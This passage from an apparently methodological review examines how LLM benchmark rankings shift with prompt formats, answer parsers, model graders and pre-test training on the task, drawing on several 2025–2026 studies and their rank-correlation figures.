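Changing the prompt format can also involve scoring errors, because the parser marked a reply wrong if it couldn't parse it. Replies were limited to eight tokens, so a model that began by restating the question might never reach its answer. The parser also converted each reply to capitals before looking for a standalone letter from A to D, so it would score "It is a metal" as option A.

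Such errors could explain part of the switch between letters and digits. With the options in their original order, digits lowered even the score of the winner, Qwen3-14b, from 79.9% to 62.7%. Lim and Lim found that digits raised scores on average, so the effect of a label probably depends on the rest of the prompt and on the parser. Parupudi's published data include how often the parser failed on each item, but the paper doesn't separate those failures from wrong answers.

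The 26 configurations also say little about models that reason before they answer, since eight tokens leave no room for it.

### Why neighbouring models tie on stable items

Parupudi claims that models next to each other in the reference ranking tie on the items they answer stably, meaning those a model gets right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26. Each of the eleven pairs of neighbours had between 72 and 336 items that were stable for both models. On those items, five pairs had identical results, four differed on a single item, and two had differences that cancelled out. Parupudi concludes that unstable items account for an average of 95.7% of the gap between neighbours.

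That conclusion depends on a very demanding definition of stability, under which one unsuitable configuration can make most items unstable. Gemma4-31b scored 31% in its worst configuration and 88% in the reference one, so at least 65% of the items it got right in the reference configuration must have been marked wrong in the worst one, whatever happened in the other 24.

The definition also excludes many items that one model can answer and the other can't. Suppose the first model gets an item right in all six option orders, while the second can't answer it and always replies "A". The correct answer will usually be option A in at least one order, so the second model will get the item right at least once. The item is then not stable for that model and drops out of the comparison. With the six orders Parupudi used, this happens whichever letter the second model always gives, except that a model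 that always replies "C" never gets credit if the correct option came first in the original order.

The two models can therefore differ on an item in the stable set only if one is always right and the other always selects a wrong option. Such items should be rare even when one model is much more capable than the other, so the ties are weak evidence that the reference ranking is arbitrary.

Parupudi responds to the related objection that unstable items are simply hard by noting that items every configuration gets wrong count as stable. Parupudi also finds a correlation of 0.28 between an item's instability and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. But this correlation would also arise from items where strong models know the answer and weak models guess.

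The changes in rank don't depend on the definition of stability. They also remain without TruthfulQA, where the correct answer always came first in the reference configuration. On the other three datasets, the average tau was 0.41 instead of 0.42, though Mixtral-8x7b lost its first place and the number of winners fell to three.

Small test sets made first place less certain. An average of 5.1 models came first in at least one configuration when the test set had 100 random items, and 5.7 when it had the 100 items that best separated strong models from weak ones. Evaluators often keep such items to save money, but Parupudi warns that this can make a ranking less stable.

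### When a model grader steadies the ranking

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, and measured how well the rankings from different templates agreed. They did this once with standard scoring (option probabilities for multiple choice, a parser for mathematics) and once with a model grader that had the reference answer. These are the average rank correlations between templates:

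| Benchmark | Models | Standard scoring | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates was 28 points when answers were scored by option probabilities, but only half a point with the model grader. An older Gemma model similarly moved from last to second when evaluators read its full text instead of its first token. On MATH, rankings were just as stable with a parser that simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, so a model grader isn't always necessary.

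Four models form only six pairs, so the figures in the first three rows are rough. The grader also didn't remove all of the instability. Human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each dataset under all twelve templates. Correctness was the same across all twelve for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. For the other 48% of GPQA-Diamond questions, the template affected whether the model answered correctly, and better scoring can't remove that variation.

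Hua and colleagues also scored the ARC-Challenge answers twice, changing only the grader, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-4o-mini. All seven models kept their ranks, and no average score moved by more than a point. The choice of scoring has mattered more on other tests. For example, rankings changed when Chandak and colleagues replaced multiple choice with answer matching.

*JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a grader's judgments can also depend on the wording of its own prompt. A ranking that stays the same when the tested models' prompts change doesn't rule this out, so an evaluator has to measure it separately.

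### What changes after training on the task

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) made rankings agree better by changing the models instead of the scoring. For each of 24 benchmarks, they trained a separate copy of each of 61 pretrained and instruction-tuned models (up to 14 billion parameters) on the benchmark's training data, then ranked the copies on its test items.

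With this training, the average tau between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of pairs of models ranked in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. One of the largest changes was for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions with written answers, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

This doesn't contradict Parupudi's results. Parupudi kept the models and items fixed and changed the prompts and scoring, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept each benchmark's scoring fixed and tested whether a ranking on one benchmark predicts the ranking on another. Even with a high tau in their study, ranks on every benchmark could change a lot if an evaluator switched from letters to cloze prompts.

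A model trained on thousands of similar questions before the test no longer faces an unfamiliar task, so its score doesn't measure held-out performance. Zhang and colleagues call this score the model's "potential" and recommend it to developers choosing a model for further training. They reserve direct testing for models that people will use without further training.

The training may improve agreement by reducing differences in how much the models had already practised the task, which is the explanation Zhang and colleagues favour. It can also teach every model the expected answer format, as Faysse and colleagues saw with exact match. This second effect probably matters more on NQ-Open and GSM8K, where models write their answers, than on the other 22 benchmarks, which use option probabilities. Repeating the 26-configuration test on models trained this way would show whether the training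 also makes rankings less sensitive to scoring.

Instruction tuning seems to hide some of a model's potential. Zhang and colleagues ranked models by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025, before training them on the benchmarks, and compared this ranking with the models' benchmark rankings after training. The two rankings agreed more closely for pretrained models (average tau 0.78) than for instruction-tuned ones (0.51).

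### Other tests from 2026

Several other studies found that most of a ranking stayed the same when the method changed, though some of the changes in method were mild. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which tests how far a model's style shifts with the prompt, combines several measures into one score. When the researchers changed the weights, tau with the published ranking stayed at 0.79 or above, and the same four models stayed at the top and the same two at the bottom. But every version combined much the same measures of the same outputs, so some agreement was almost guaranteed.

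*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares scores from its own evaluation program with HELM's. The scores often differed considerably, but the order of the models often stayed the same. However, only three models appeared in both sets, and two random rankings of three models match one time in six.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found much weaker agreement between two cybersecurity benchmarks that pose similar tasks. For the same ten models, tau was 0.29 on rating the severity of software vulnerabilities and 0.24 on identifying attackers. The benchmarks used incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers, but they also used separate sets of questions, so the scoring rules may explain only part of the disagreement.

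*MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, tested 15 models with three versions of each prompt. The overall rankings had an average tau of 0.68. A typical model's score varied by 0.034 between versions, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Models in the middle of the table were so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move one several places, but the strong models stayed clearly ahead of the weak ones.
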